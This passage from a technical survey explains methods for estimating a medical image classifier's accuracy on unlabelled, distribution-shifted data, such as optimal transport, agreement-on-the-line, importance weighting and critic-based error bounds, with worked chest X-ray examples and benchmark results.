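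Class-specific corrections matter most in segmentation, where software assigns a class to every pixel of a scan. Nearly all pixels in a brain scan are background, so a threshold chosen for all pixels together gives little information about the lesion. Segmentation is usually measured by the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes. Li and colleagues estimate this score by substituting calibrated probabilities for the unknown true region. On artificially distorted scans of stroke patients, class-specific thresholds cut the mean error of the estimate from 30.4 to 1.6 points.

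The drawback is that each correction is based on fewer labels. If the classifier predicts "other disease" for only 20 validation X-rays and is right about 16 of them, the 95% margin of error on that class's accuracy is about 18 percentage points either way.

### Optimal transport to the source class mix

Suppose a classifier predicts "healthy" for every patient in a clinic where half the patients have pneumonia. At least half of its predictions must be wrong, even if its confidence is high. Average confidence doesn't account for this because it is calculated from each prediction's score separately. In *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that average confidence was a less accurate estimate when the mix of predicted classes was further from the true mix, and they based a method on this finding.

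The method assumes that the classes are as common in the live data as in the source data. It creates as many labels as there are live X-rays, in the source proportions, and gives each X-ray one. The penalty for giving an X-ray a label is 1 minus the softmax output for that label. An algorithm finds the assignment with the lowest total penalty, and the average penalty is the estimated error. This is an example of optimal transport, which means moving one distribution onto another with the lowest total penalty.

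Take four live X-rays and a source mix of half healthy and half pneumonia:

| Output for healthy | Output for pneumonia | Predicted class | Assigned label | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | healthy | healthy | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | healthy | healthy | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | healthy | pneumonia | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | healthy | pneumonia | 0.6 |

The average cost is 0.4, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Average confidence gives an estimate of 75%. If half the patients really have pneumonia, true accuracy is 50%.

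If every X-ray can take the label the classifier scores highest, the estimated error is 1 minus the average confidence. Fixing how many X-rays get each label can only raise that estimate, so the transport estimate of the error is never lower than the one from average confidence. That helps a safety officer, because average confidence usually overstates a classifier's accuracy. Lu and colleagues also proved that, if the class mix has not changed, the transport estimate is at least half the distance between the predicted and true class mixes. In the example, this guarantees an estimated error of at least 25%, however badly calibrated the classifier is.

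The transport method's estimate is exact when the average softmax output for the labels it assigns equals the accuracy, which ordinary calibration does not ensure. For example, a classifier might give every X-ray 0.7 for healthy and 0.3 for pneumonia, in a population where 70% are healthy. Average confidence correctly estimates the error at 30%. The transport method has to label 30% of the X-rays "pneumonia". Each of these counts as 0.7 of an error and each of the rest counts as 0.3, so the estimated error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%.

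A second version deals with this by setting a threshold on the costs. Lu and colleagues choose the threshold so that the share of validation X-rays with costs at or above it equals the classifier's error rate on the validation data. The share of live X-rays at or above the same threshold is then the estimated error rate. As before, the estimate is correct when two kinds of cases balance, here correct predictions with a high cost and wrong ones with a low cost. In the constant-classifier example, any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 gives the correct estimate of 30%.

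Both versions depend on the class mix. If all four patients in the table were healthy, every prediction would be right and the estimate of 60% would be 40 points too low. Lu and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem on a collection of online comments whose class mix differed from the source. A hospital that knows its own disease rates from other records could use those instead of the source rates. Computing time is a smaller problem. It grows with the cube of the number of inputs, so Lu and colleagues worked in batches of up to 10,000, each taking about ten seconds.

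### Confidence and spread over classes

The nuclear norm also uses the mix of predictions, but it does not use the source labels. Deng and colleagues (2023) observed that networks that perform poorly under a shift tend to assign most inputs to a few classes. On corrupted ImageNet images, a measure of how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy for each of four networks, even though it ignored confidence.

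To combine spread with confidence, Deng and colleagues write the softmax outputs as a matrix *P* with one row for each of *n* inputs and one column for each of *k* classes. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in each of several perpendicular directions. Dividing by the largest possible value gives a number that does not depend on the size of the test set:

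normalised nuclear norm = (sum of the singular values of *P*) / √(min(*n*, *k*) · *n*)

With four inputs and two classes:

| Softmax outputs | Average confidence | Normalised nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) twice and (0, 1) twice | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.8, 0.2) twice and (0.2, 0.8) twice | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (1, 0) four times | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| (0.5, 0.5) four times | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Average confidence is highest for the classifier that puts everything in one class with complete certainty, but the nuclear norm is lower for that classifier than for a less certain one that uses both classes.

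Although the nuclear norm looks like an accuracy in this table, it has to be converted into one using a line fitted to labelled test sets, as Deng and colleagues did with their 95 corrupted sets. The estimate is exact only if the live data fall on that line. The nuclear norm is also higher when predictions are spread evenly across the classes, which is misleading where one class really is much more common. In Deng and colleagues' tests it stayed reliable when the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as common as the most common one, but not at 0.2 or below. In many hospitals, healthy X-rays may outnumber those with a given disease by more than five to one. For such cases, Deng and colleagues suggest comparing the predictions with the expected class mix instead of an even one, but they leave this for later work.

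### Disagreement between two networks

Developers can estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels by training a second network on the same data, but with different random starting values, and counting how often the two disagree on the live inputs. The disagreement rate is the estimated error rate. If the second network disagreed with the hospital's classifier on 2,400 of the 10,000 X-rays, the estimated accuracy would be 76%.

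Disagreements include every case where the first network is wrong and the second is right, and they also count cases where both are wrong in different ways. They miss cases where both make the same mistake, and they wrongly include cases where only the second network is wrong. So the estimate is exact when these two numbers are equal:

X-rays on which both networks give the same wrong answer = X-rays on which only the second network is wrong

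If networks are calibrated, two of them should disagree as often, on average, as one of them is wrong. Suppose a network is trained very many times, and 70% of the resulting networks call a certain X-ray pneumonia while 30% call it healthy. Calibration here means that 70% of all X-rays with that split really show pneumonia. On these X-rays, two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.42. Garg and colleagues credit the general result to Yiding Jiang and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one behind the trust score. The result holds on average over many trainings, so a single pair of networks can deviate from it.

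This method also requires calibration on the live data, but for the whole collection of networks. If a shift leads both networks to make the same mistakes, they agree and the estimated error is too low. A hospital that bought its classifier may also be unable to train a second one, because that requires the vendor's training data.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used agreement between networks in a way that does not require the disagreement rate to equal the error. They built on work by Miller and colleagues, who had plotted the live accuracy of many networks against their source accuracy and found that the points often lie close to a straight line. Finding that line requires live labels. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks, which can be measured without labels, often follows nearly the same line.

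The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

1. Collect several neural networks trained for the same task.
2. For every pair, measure how often the two agree on source data and how often they agree on live data.
3. Convert each share with the probit function Φ<sup>−1</sup>, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, which makes the points lie closer to a straight line.
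4. Fit the line Φ<sup>−1</sup>(live agreement) = *a* · Φ<sup>−1</sup>(source agreement) + *b*.
5. Put the classifier's source accuracy into the same formula to get its live accuracy.

The source accuracy of 80% is 0.84 on the probit scale. If the hospital found *a* = 0.9 and *b* = −0.2, the line would give 0.9 × 0.84 − 0.2 = 0.56, which converts back to an accuracy of 71%.

The other method also uses how often the particular network agrees with the rest on live data. For each pair of networks,

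average live accuracy = live agreement + *a* · (average source accuracy − source agreement)

with every term on the probit scale. Take two networks that are each 80% accurate on source data, agree on 85% of it, and agree on 78% of the live data. With *a* = 0.9 the right-hand side is 0.77 + 0.9 × (0.84 − 1.04) = 0.59, or an average accuracy of about 72%. Every pair supplies one such equation, and least squares finds the accuracies that fit them all best. This takes at least three networks.

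Unlike other methods, this approach lets users check whether to trust its estimate without live labels. On six shifts, the agreement points lay almost exactly on a line, with an R² of at least 0.97, and so did the accuracies. On tissue images from a new hospital, the R² was only 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy. A user who saw the scattered agreement points would know not to trust the estimate.

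The check shows whether agreement follows a line, but not whether accuracy follows the same one. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, both fits had an R² above 0.99 but the lines differed. For a network with a source accuracy of 95%, the agreement line gives an accuracy of about 88% on the new data, and the accuracy line gives about 84%. Baek and colleagues found that agreement often followed a line with the wrong slope for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other models that are not neural networks. A hospital using the method with random forests could therefore pass the check and still get a wrong accuracy estimate.

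The same can happen with modern neural networks. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, and adjust it briefly for their own task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that when copies of one foundation model were adjusted separately, shuffling the training data or giving each copy a different part of it did not make them differ enough for the method to work. The copies made much the same mistakes on the shifted data, so they agreed nearly as often as on source data. The agreement line was straight but too close to the diagonal, which makes the accuracy estimates too high.

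Starting each copy with a different random final layer reliably brought the two lines together for both images and text. For text, using copies of different foundation models also worked. Image models trained on different datasets can have the same source accuracy but differ in how well they withstand a shift, so a single line may not fit them all.

Training many networks just for monitoring takes a lot of compute. Baek and colleagues show that versions of a single network, saved at different points in its training, can replace the separate networks, with a somewhat larger error. But a buyer who receives only the finished classifier has nothing to compare it with.

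### Learned evaluators and foundation-model guidance

Two methods from 2026 use outside knowledge. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaEvaluator, a small neural network that learns from other models how accuracy changes with the data. It takes as input three distances between a model's internal representations of its training data and of the new data. It also takes a context vector, a short list of numbers that describes how that model behaves.

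Pham and colleagues trained it on a pool of reference models whose accuracy they had measured on many shifted datasets. They made the image datasets by editing photographs with a generative model, changing features such as lighting, background and camera angle in ways intended to preserve the class. Training alternates between adjusting each model's context vector with the shared network fixed and adjusting the shared network with the context vectors fixed.

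For a new model, MetaEvaluator keeps the shared network and fits only a new context vector, using the new model's accuracy on some of the labelled synthetic datasets. It then computes the three distances for the unlabelled live data and returns an accuracy estimate. The process takes one or two minutes per model. In tests on unfamiliar image classifiers, the mean error was 3.8 points.

The method needs no labels for the live data, but it needs labelled data of a similar kind. The hospital would have to obtain synthetic X-rays whose original diagnoses were still correct after editing. Pham and colleagues used an image-text network to confirm that an edited photograph still showed the right object, but such a check may not be reliable for a faint sign of pneumonia. The hospital would also need the vendor's training images to compute the distances. The estimate is right only if distance and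 accuracy are related in the same way under the real shift as under the synthetic ones.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use a foundation model as a second opinion. Their method, FRAP, starts with a network such as CLIP, which can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. It has four steps:

1. Rescale CLIP's outputs with a temperature, chosen so that on the live data they resemble the classifier's outputs as closely as possible. Without this step CLIP gives nearly the same probability to every class.
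2. For each image, average the two sets of outputs, with weights in proportion to each model's confidence.
3. Multiply the classifier's output for each class by the averaged output for that class, and add up the products. The sum is the score.
4. Set a threshold on source data, as in average thresholded confidence, and count the live scores at or below it.

For the X-ray with outputs 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05, suppose that CLIP's rescaled outputs are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60, with the highest for "healthy". The classifier gets a weight of 0.86/(0.86 + 0.60) = 0.59, the averaged outputs are 0.59, 0.14 and 0.28, and the score is 0.53. If CLIP had given the same outputs as the classifier, the score would have been 0.75. A confident mistake, which the classifier's own confidence would never reveal, can therefore score below the threshold if the foundation model does not make the same mistake.

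FRAP's final count is exact under the same balance condition as any other threshold method's. Whether the foundation model helps to keep that balance depends on how well its training covers the task. The ten test datasets contain digits, everyday photographs and satellite images, but no medical scans. Even on these datasets, the choice of foundation model affected FRAP's mean error, which was 6.5 points with CLIP and 7.3 with SigLIP, a similar network. The thresholded transport method reached 6.7 without any foundation model. The temperature is another weak point, because FRAP sets it by matching the classifier's outputs on the live data, where the classifier may be overconfident.

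## Why distribution shift can break the link

The estimates for the hospital's 10,000 X-rays range from 69% to 79%, and collecting more unlabelled X-rays would not show which one is right. Garg and colleagues proved that nobody can work out a classifier's live accuracy from unlabelled data without an assumption about the shift. This is true even for someone who knows exactly what the source distribution is and how often each input occurs in the live data.

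### What unlabelled data leave open

A quantity is identifiable if the available information allows only one value for it. Here we know the source distribution *p*<sub>s</sub>(*x*, *y*) and the distribution of live inputs *p*<sub>t</sub>(*x*), but not *p*<sub>t</sub>(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given a live input. The theorem is that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on live data is identifiable if and only if this information and the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible *p*<sub>t</sub>(*y* | *x*).

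One half of the proof is simple. If only one *p*<sub>t</sub>(*y* | *x*) is possible, then

live accuracy = Σ *p*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) · *p*<sub>t</sub>(predicted class | *x*)

and every term is known. For the other half, suppose there are two classes and two candidates for *p*<sub>t</sub>(*y* | *x*) that both fit the information. Build a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever the first candidate gives class 1 a higher probability than the second candidate does, and class 1 wherever it gives class 1 a lower probability. This classifier makes more errors if the first candidate is true. Since both candidates fit everything we know, we cannot tell which error rate is correct.

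The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two candidates, whereas a hospital has one fixed classifier, whose accuracy may happen to be the same under both. For example, it might be 5 points more accurate under the second candidate on half of the X-rays and 5 points less accurate on the other half. The theorem therefore rules out a method that works for all classifiers and all shifts, but allows one that works for some of them.

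*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar limit for prediction sets, the lists of labels described earlier. The proof amounts to comparing two hospitals with identical X-rays. In one, many patients with a certain disease have an unusual kind of X-ray, so the lists for those X-rays must include the disease. In the other, no patient with the disease has that kind of X-ray, so including the disease is a mistake. Without labels, any method must produce the same lists for both hospitals.

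### One set of X-rays, three answers

A simpler X-ray classifier shows how much the assumption matters. It predicts "pneumonia" if the X-ray shows a cloudy patch and "healthy" if the X-ray is clear. In the source data, half the patients have pneumonia. The X-ray is clear for 90% of healthy patients and 30% of patients with pneumonia. The classifier is right for 90% of healthy patients and 70% of patients with pneumonia, so its accuracy is 80%.

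In the source data, 60% of the X-rays are clear, and 75% of those clear X-rays come from healthy patients (45 / 60). Of the X-rays with a patch, 87.5% come from patients with pneumonia (35 / 40).

At a new hospital, 78% of X-rays are clear. Since an X-ray in this example is either clear or not, that percentage is all the hospital can learn without labels. Three explanations fit it equally well:

| Kind of shift | Clear X-rays from healthy patients | X-rays with a patch from patients with pneumonia | Live patients with pneumonia | Live accuracy |
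|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 75% | 87.5% | 38.75% | 77.75% |
| Label shift | 92.3% | 63.6% | 20% | 86% |
| Concept shift | anything | anything | anything | 0% to 100% |

Covariate shift could occur if a nearby clinic started treating some of the patients whose X-rays show a patch. Each kind of X-ray would indicate illness as often as before, so accuracy would be 0.78 × 75% + 0.22 × 87.5% = 77.75%.

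Label shift would occur if pneumonia were simply less common. If *h* is the share of healthy patients, then 0.9*h* + 0.3(1 − *h*) = 0.78, so *h* = 0.8. The classifier would still be right for 90% of healthy patients and 70% of the others, so its accuracy would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.

Under concept shift, for example if radiologists changed their definition of pneumonia, we could no longer tell from the source data how a clear X-ray should be labelled, so the classifier's accuracy on the live data could be anything.

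Suppose the classifier is calibrated on source data, with confidence 0.75 on clear X-rays and 0.875 on the rest. Its average confidence on live data is 77.75%, which equals its accuracy under covariate shift. Anyone who calibrates on source data and uses average confidence to estimate accuracy is therefore assuming covariate shift here, knowingly or not. If pneumonia has become rarer instead, the estimate is 8.25 points too low. Difference of confidences gives the same estimate, because this classifier was not overconfident on source data. Average thresholded confidence, with ties broken at random, gives 74%, which is wrong under both assumptions.

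Garg and colleagues illustrate the conflict with inputs that follow a bell curve in each class. Their claim that covariate shift and label shift give different errors for every classifier is too strong, because one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. Their general theorem does not depend on this example. Suppose 10% of healthy patients and 90% of patients with pneumonia had a patch, and the source classes were still equally common. The classifier would then be right 90% of the time for each class and each kind of X-ray, so both assumptions would give 90% accuracy for any live mix. The two assumptions usually give different accuracies when the classifier's accuracy varies between classes or kinds of input.

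Outside information can narrow the range. If other records show that 20% of the new hospital's patients have pneumonia, pure covariate shift is impossible, because it would imply 38.75%. Label shift fits, but so do other explanations. The classifier predicts pneumonia for 22% of patients, so its accuracy is between 58%, if none of those patients have it, and 98%, if they include everyone who does.

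### What the label-shift assumption provides

Under label shift, the classifier's error rate within each class stays the same, so the hospital needs to estimate only the new class proportions. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) gives the formula for two classes:

live error = π · (share of positives missed) + (1 − π) · (share of negatives flagged)

Here π is the share of positives in the live data, meaning patients with pneumonia. The error rates on positives and negatives come from labelled source data. If those rates are 30% and 10%, and π = 0.2, the overall error is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. The paper's theorem applies the formula separately to each group, so the estimate would remain valid even if pneumonia became more common among older patients and rarer among younger ones.

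The hospital can work out π from the predictions, as in the calculation of *h* above, but only if the classifier's predictions differ enough between the two classes. That calculation divides by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so an error of one point in the share of clear X-rays becomes an error of 1.7 points in *h*. If 55% of healthy patients and 45% of patients with pneumonia had clear X-rays, the divisor would be 0.1 and the same error would become 10 points.

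Unlabelled data can sometimes disprove label shift. If 95% of the live X-rays were clear, no mixture of the two classes could produce that rate, because even healthy patients have clear X-rays only 90% of the time. Covariate shift is harder to disprove, because it is consistent with any mix of live inputs that also occur in the source data.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the hospital can reuse its labelled source data by giving more weight to the kinds of X-ray that have become more common. The weight of an input is

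*w*(*x*) = *p*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>s</sub>(*x*)

and the estimated live accuracy is the average of *w*(*x*) over the source data, counting only correct predictions. In the example, clear X-rays get a weight of 0.78/0.60 = 1.3 and the others 0.22/0.40 = 0.55. Correct predictions on clear X-rays make up 45% of the source data, and correct predictions on the others make up 35%. The estimate is 1.3 × 45% + 0.55 × 35% = 77.75%.

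Real X-rays don't come in two kinds that one can count. The usual solution is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from live ones. If it gives an input probability *q* of being live, the weight is

*w*(*x*) = (*n*<sub>source</sub> / *n*<sub>live</sub>) · *q*/(1 − *q*)

With 1,000 source and 10,000 live X-rays, an X-ray with *q* = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.1 × 19 = 1.9.

Importance weighting works only if every kind of live input also occurs in the source data. If 15% of the live X-rays are of children and the source data contain only adults, weighting cannot estimate accuracy on the children. Suppose the weighted accuracy for adults is 80%. Overall accuracy could then be anything from 68%, if every prediction for a child is wrong, to 83%, if every one is right.

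Thin overlap also makes the weighted estimate less precise. Suppose older patients account for 20 of the 1,000 source X-rays but half of the live ones. Each of those 20 gets a weight of 25, and each of the other 980 gets 0.51. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², gives 78, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as an unweighted one based on 78 X-rays.

### A covariate shift that the scores hide

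Reweighting by confidence level, as in the previous section, is easier than reweighting by input, but it requires a different assumption. Garg and colleagues' toy model, the X-rays with a sometimes misleading mark in the corner, shows the difference. The threshold method still worked when the mark was misleading more often, but it overestimated accuracy when the real evidence also became weaker, which moves the images closer to the boundary between the classes.

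Both changes are covariate shifts, because the real evidence determines the diagnosis throughout. Accuracy is therefore identifiable in both cases. When the mark misleads on half of the images and the strength of the evidence ranges from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, the methods give these estimates:

| Method | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting by input | 60%, which is correct |
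| Average thresholded confidence | 70% |
| Average confidence, calibrated on source data | 75% |

Calibration fails here because two different kinds of image get the same confidence. When the mark misleads, evidence of strength 3 gives a wrong prediction and evidence of strength 5 gives a right one, with the same confidence because both are equally far from the tipping point of 4. On source data, the classifier is right half the time at each low confidence value. At the new hospital, images with strengths between 5 and 8 no longer occur, so most of the correct low-confidence predictions are missing. This change is detectable from the images but not from the confidence values alone.

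Even for the change the threshold method handles, Garg and colleagues' guarantee depends on how many source images have a misleading mark. If 100 of 1,000 do, their formula limits the error to 22.5 points with 95% probability. The actual error would usually be much smaller, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful to the hospital.

### NannyML's method

Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, combine importance weighting with calibration. Three of the four authors work for NannyML, the company behind the monitoring library mentioned earlier, so they have a commercial interest in the results. Their method, PAPE, is for classifiers with two classes and has three steps:

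1. Estimate a weight for every source input, using a second classifier as described above.
2. Fit a calibration curve from scores to labels on the source data, with each example counted according to its weight.
3. Apply the curve to the live scores and average the resulting probabilities of being right.

In the earlier example of X-rays with confidence 0.8, the classifier was less accurate for older patients, and their share of these X-rays rose from 50% to 80%. PAPE gives younger patients' X-rays a weight of 0.4 and older patients' a weight of 1.6, and the weighted curve converts a confidence of 0.8 into the correct 0.74. With exact weights and enough data, PAPE would also give the correct 60% in the toy model.

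Białek and colleagues tested it on US census data, with five prediction tasks, the 50 states and five types of classifier. After they removed unsuitable cases, 959 combinations remained. For each one they trained the classifier on data from 2015, fitted the estimation methods on 2016 and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018, in batches of 2,000 people. They divided each error by the standard error of accuracy in a batch of that size. The last column below converts the results to percentage points for a classifier that is 80% accurate:

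| Method | Mean error in standard errors | Mean error in points |
|---|---|---|
| PAPE | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Importance weighting | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Average calibrated confidence, unweighted | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| Difference of confidences, with a fitted line | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 1.41 |
| Reusing the 2016 accuracy | 1.68 | 1.50 |

Chance variation between batches would by itself produce a mean error of about 0.8 standard errors, so PAPE came close to the best possible result. Its lead over importance weighting was real but small, about 0.05 points. The lead was larger for the F1 score, where PAPE's error was 0.91 standard errors, compared with 1.06 for importance weighting. PAPE also did better than the other methods when performance had changed a lot.

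The test was fairly gentle because each classifier stayed in the same state and the live data were only one or two years newer than the reference data. A hospital that buys a classifier from elsewhere faces a bigger change. Białek and colleagues acknowledge that PAPE does not work under concept shift, or when live inputs fall in regions the source data do not cover.

### Bounding the error with a critic

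For the safety officer, a guaranteed minimum accuracy may be more useful than a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, propose a way to get one. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two ways of labelling inputs as

Δ = (share of live inputs on which they disagree) − (share of source inputs on which they disagree)

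A classifier disagrees with the true labels exactly when it is wrong, so

live error = source error + Δ(classifier, true labels)

The last term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it by training a second model, the critic, to agree with the classifier on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on live data. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels, then with probability 1 − δ

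live error ≤ source error + Δ(classifier, critic) + √[(*n*<sub>S</sub> + 4*n*<sub>T</sub>) ln(1/δ) / (2*n*<sub>S</sub>*n*<sub>T</sub>)]

where *n*<sub>S</sub> and *n*<sub>T</sub> are the numbers of source and live inputs. Suppose the critic disagrees with the hospital's classifier on 4% of the 1,000 source X-rays and 16% of the 10,000 live ones, none of which it saw in training. The discrepancy is 12 points. With δ = 0.01 the sampling term is 9.7 points, so the error is at most 20 + 12 + 9.7 = 41.7%, and accuracy is at least 58.3%.

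In the example with clear and cloudy X-rays, the worst-case critic disagrees with the classifier on every clear X-ray. Clear X-rays make up 60% of the source data and 78% of the live data, so Δ is 18 points. Ignoring sampling error, this gives a lower bound of 62% on live accuracy. The bound holds under covariate shift, where accuracy is 77.75%, and under label shift, where it is 86%, but a new definition of pneumonia could push accuracy below 62%.

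The weak point is the assumption that the critic's discrepancy is large enough. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. Nobody can check it without live labels. They defend it by arguing that the critic, a simple linear model built on the network's features or outputs, is chosen to make the classifier look bad, while the true labels are not. If every reasonably simple rule that fits the source labels implies a low live error, they consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true rule.

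In tests on 11 image datasets, the bound held in 98.9% of cases for networks trained in the usual ways, with critics that used the network's outputs. However, it was pessimistic, differing from the true error by 15.0 points on average. Average thresholded confidence had a mean error of only 6.7 points, but it overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases. Subtracting a safety margin chosen on other datasets raised the share of its estimates that did not overestimate accuracy to 94.4%, and raised its mean error to 15.0 points, the same as the bound's. Much of the bound's reliability could therefore come from pessimism alone. But when the adjusted estimates failed, they were nearly 9 points too high on average, compared with about 0.1 points for the bound's failures.

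The bound is less reliable for networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, where it held in only 75% of cases. These methods train the network to represent source and live inputs similarly. A critic then has few differences between them to use, so its discrepancy can be small even when the classifier is often wrong.

A critic can also make the bound too pessimistic. According to *ODD* (2025), critics disagree heavily with the classifier on live data even where the source and live inputs overlap. *ODD* encourages agreement there, which tightens the bound. This relies on source labels being informative about similar live inputs, which may not be true under concept shift.

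### A fault in the critic's training

A separate problem is that training can't maximise the discrepancy directly, because the number of disagreements doesn't change smoothly as one adjusts the critic. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that with more than two classes, minimising Rosenfeld and Garg's loss may not maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a critic that can learn any rule. When it doesn't, the discrepancy found is too small, so the bound is tighter than it should be and may be false.

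The fault appears where an input is slightly more common in the live data than in the source data. To maximise the discrepancy, the critic should disagree with the classifier on every such input. With *K* classes, however, the loss leads it to agree whenever

*K*/(2*K* − 2) < *p*<sub>s</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) < 1

For the three-class X-ray classifier, the lower limit is 0.75. If one kind of X-ray makes up 8% of the source data and 10% of the live data, the ratio of its source share to its live share is 0.8. This is above the limit, so the trained critic agrees with the classifier on these X-rays, even though disagreeing would add 2 percentage points to the discrepancy. With two classes the lower limit is 1, so this problem does not occur.

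Marchant and colleagues proposed a loss that penalises only the probability the critic gives to the classifier's predicted class, and proved that it does not have this fault. It found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. But with either loss, the bound failed more often than it should when δ was small. Their tests included domain-adversarial networks, which may explain some of the failures. A better loss makes the critic more likely to find a discrepancy large enough for the bound to hold, but does not guarantee it.

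### Are real shifts milder than the worst case?

Rosenfeld and Garg point out that if the true labels were the worst possible ones, accuracy after a shift would be exactly 0%. Nobody chooses live labels to defeat a classifier, so the 0% to 100% range for accuracy under concept shift exaggerates the uncertainty a hospital faces in practice.

*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) offers some evidence that real shifts are moderate. It uses data from two projects in which many sites repeated the same studies. For each pair of sites, it compares how much the participants' measured characteristics differed with how much the relationship between those characteristics and the outcome differed. On the paper's standardised scales, the difference in characteristics was generally larger. Measuring that difference doesn't require outcomes, so it could serve as a rough upper limit on the change in the relationship.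 However, the data concern the size of experimental effects, and the same pattern may not hold for a classifier's accuracy on medical images.

If the hospital knew that the classifier's chance of being right changes by at most 3 points for each kind of X-ray, the importance-weighted estimate would be off by at most 3 points, apart from errors in the weights. In the example, accuracy would be between 74.75% and 80.75%. But the hospital would have to base the 3-point figure on experience with similar shifts, and the range still includes the safety officer's limit of 75%.

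How likely *p*(*y* | *x*) is to stay nearly the same depends on the type of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that changes in the inputs dominate in image recognition, because people label different images consistently. In tabular data, such as patient records, changes in *p*(*y* | *x*) are common because important variables are missing. Suppose patients with a certain record have pneumonia 30% of the time if they smoke and 10% if they don't, but the record omits smoking. If half of these patients smoke, 20% of them have pneumonia. At a hospital where 80% of them smoke, 26% do. The same record now corresponds to a different chance of pneumonia, so the covariate-shift assumption is false even though the disease and its definition haven't changed.

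A shift can also mislead a monitor without being close to the worst case. For the classifier that looks for a patch, an outbreak that raised the share of patients with pneumonia from 50% to 80% would be an ordinary label shift. The share of clear X-rays would fall from 60% to 42%, and accuracy would fall from 80% to 74%, below the safety officer's limit. But average confidence would rise from 80% to 82.25%, because the classifier is more confident on X-rays with a patch. The hospital would conclude that the classifier had improved, unless a radiologist labelled a few dozen of the clear X-rays and found that only about 43% of them came from healthy patients, down from 75%.

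## What tests across many datasets have found

No method can estimate accuracy under every shift, but only testing can show how often the methods fail on the shifts that classifiers actually meet. One of the broadest tests is *ODP-Bench*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, which covers 1,444 trained networks, 29 shifted datasets and ten methods. For each dataset, it reports the rank correlation between a method's scores for 30 to 120 networks and those networks' true accuracies. It therefore tests how well a method helps choose between classifiers, not how well it monitors one over time.

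### Ten methods on 29 datasets

In the benchmark, a method counts as effective on a dataset if its rank correlation is above 0.7. Nine of the ten methods are effective on CIFAR-10-C, the standard collection of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The exception, a method based on average energy, has a correlation of −0.832, so the networks with the highest scores tend to be the least accurate. Reversing the sign of its scores would make the correlation positive on CIFAR-10-C but negative on the chest X-rays of CheXpert, where it is currently 0.535.

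Here are five of the methods on nine of the datasets, with the number of effective methods out of all ten:

| Test data | Average thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Nuclear norm | Agreement-on-the-line | Optimal transport with threshold | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, corrupted images | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.934 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 9 |
| NICO++, objects against new backgrounds | 0.970 | 0.742 | 0.797 | 0.932 | 0.965 | 9 |
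| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.260 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted images | 0.933 | 0.556 | 0.596 | 0.933 | 0.839 | 4 |
| Camelyon17, tissue from another hospital | 0.296 | −0.506 | 0.632 | −0.637 | 0.668 | 2 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras at new locations | 0.669 | 0.341 | 0.103 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0 |
| Waterbirds, birds against unusual backgrounds | 0.219 | 0.825 | 0.449 | 0.473 | −0.883 | 1 |
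| CelebA, faces from a rare group | 0.392 | 0.369 | 0.498 | 0.162 | −0.825 | 0 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays from a difficult group | 0.052 | −0.752 | 0.327 | −0.530 | −0.853 | 1 |

Across all methods and datasets, only 102 of the 288 correlations are above 0.7. The share is 60% on the four artificially corrupted datasets and 31% on the other 25. But only four methods are effective on ImageNet-C and two on a similar set of smaller images, both artificially corrupted, while nine are effective on NICO++, whose backgrounds vary naturally. This may be because changing the background mostly causes covariate shift and leaves the link between image and label largely intact.

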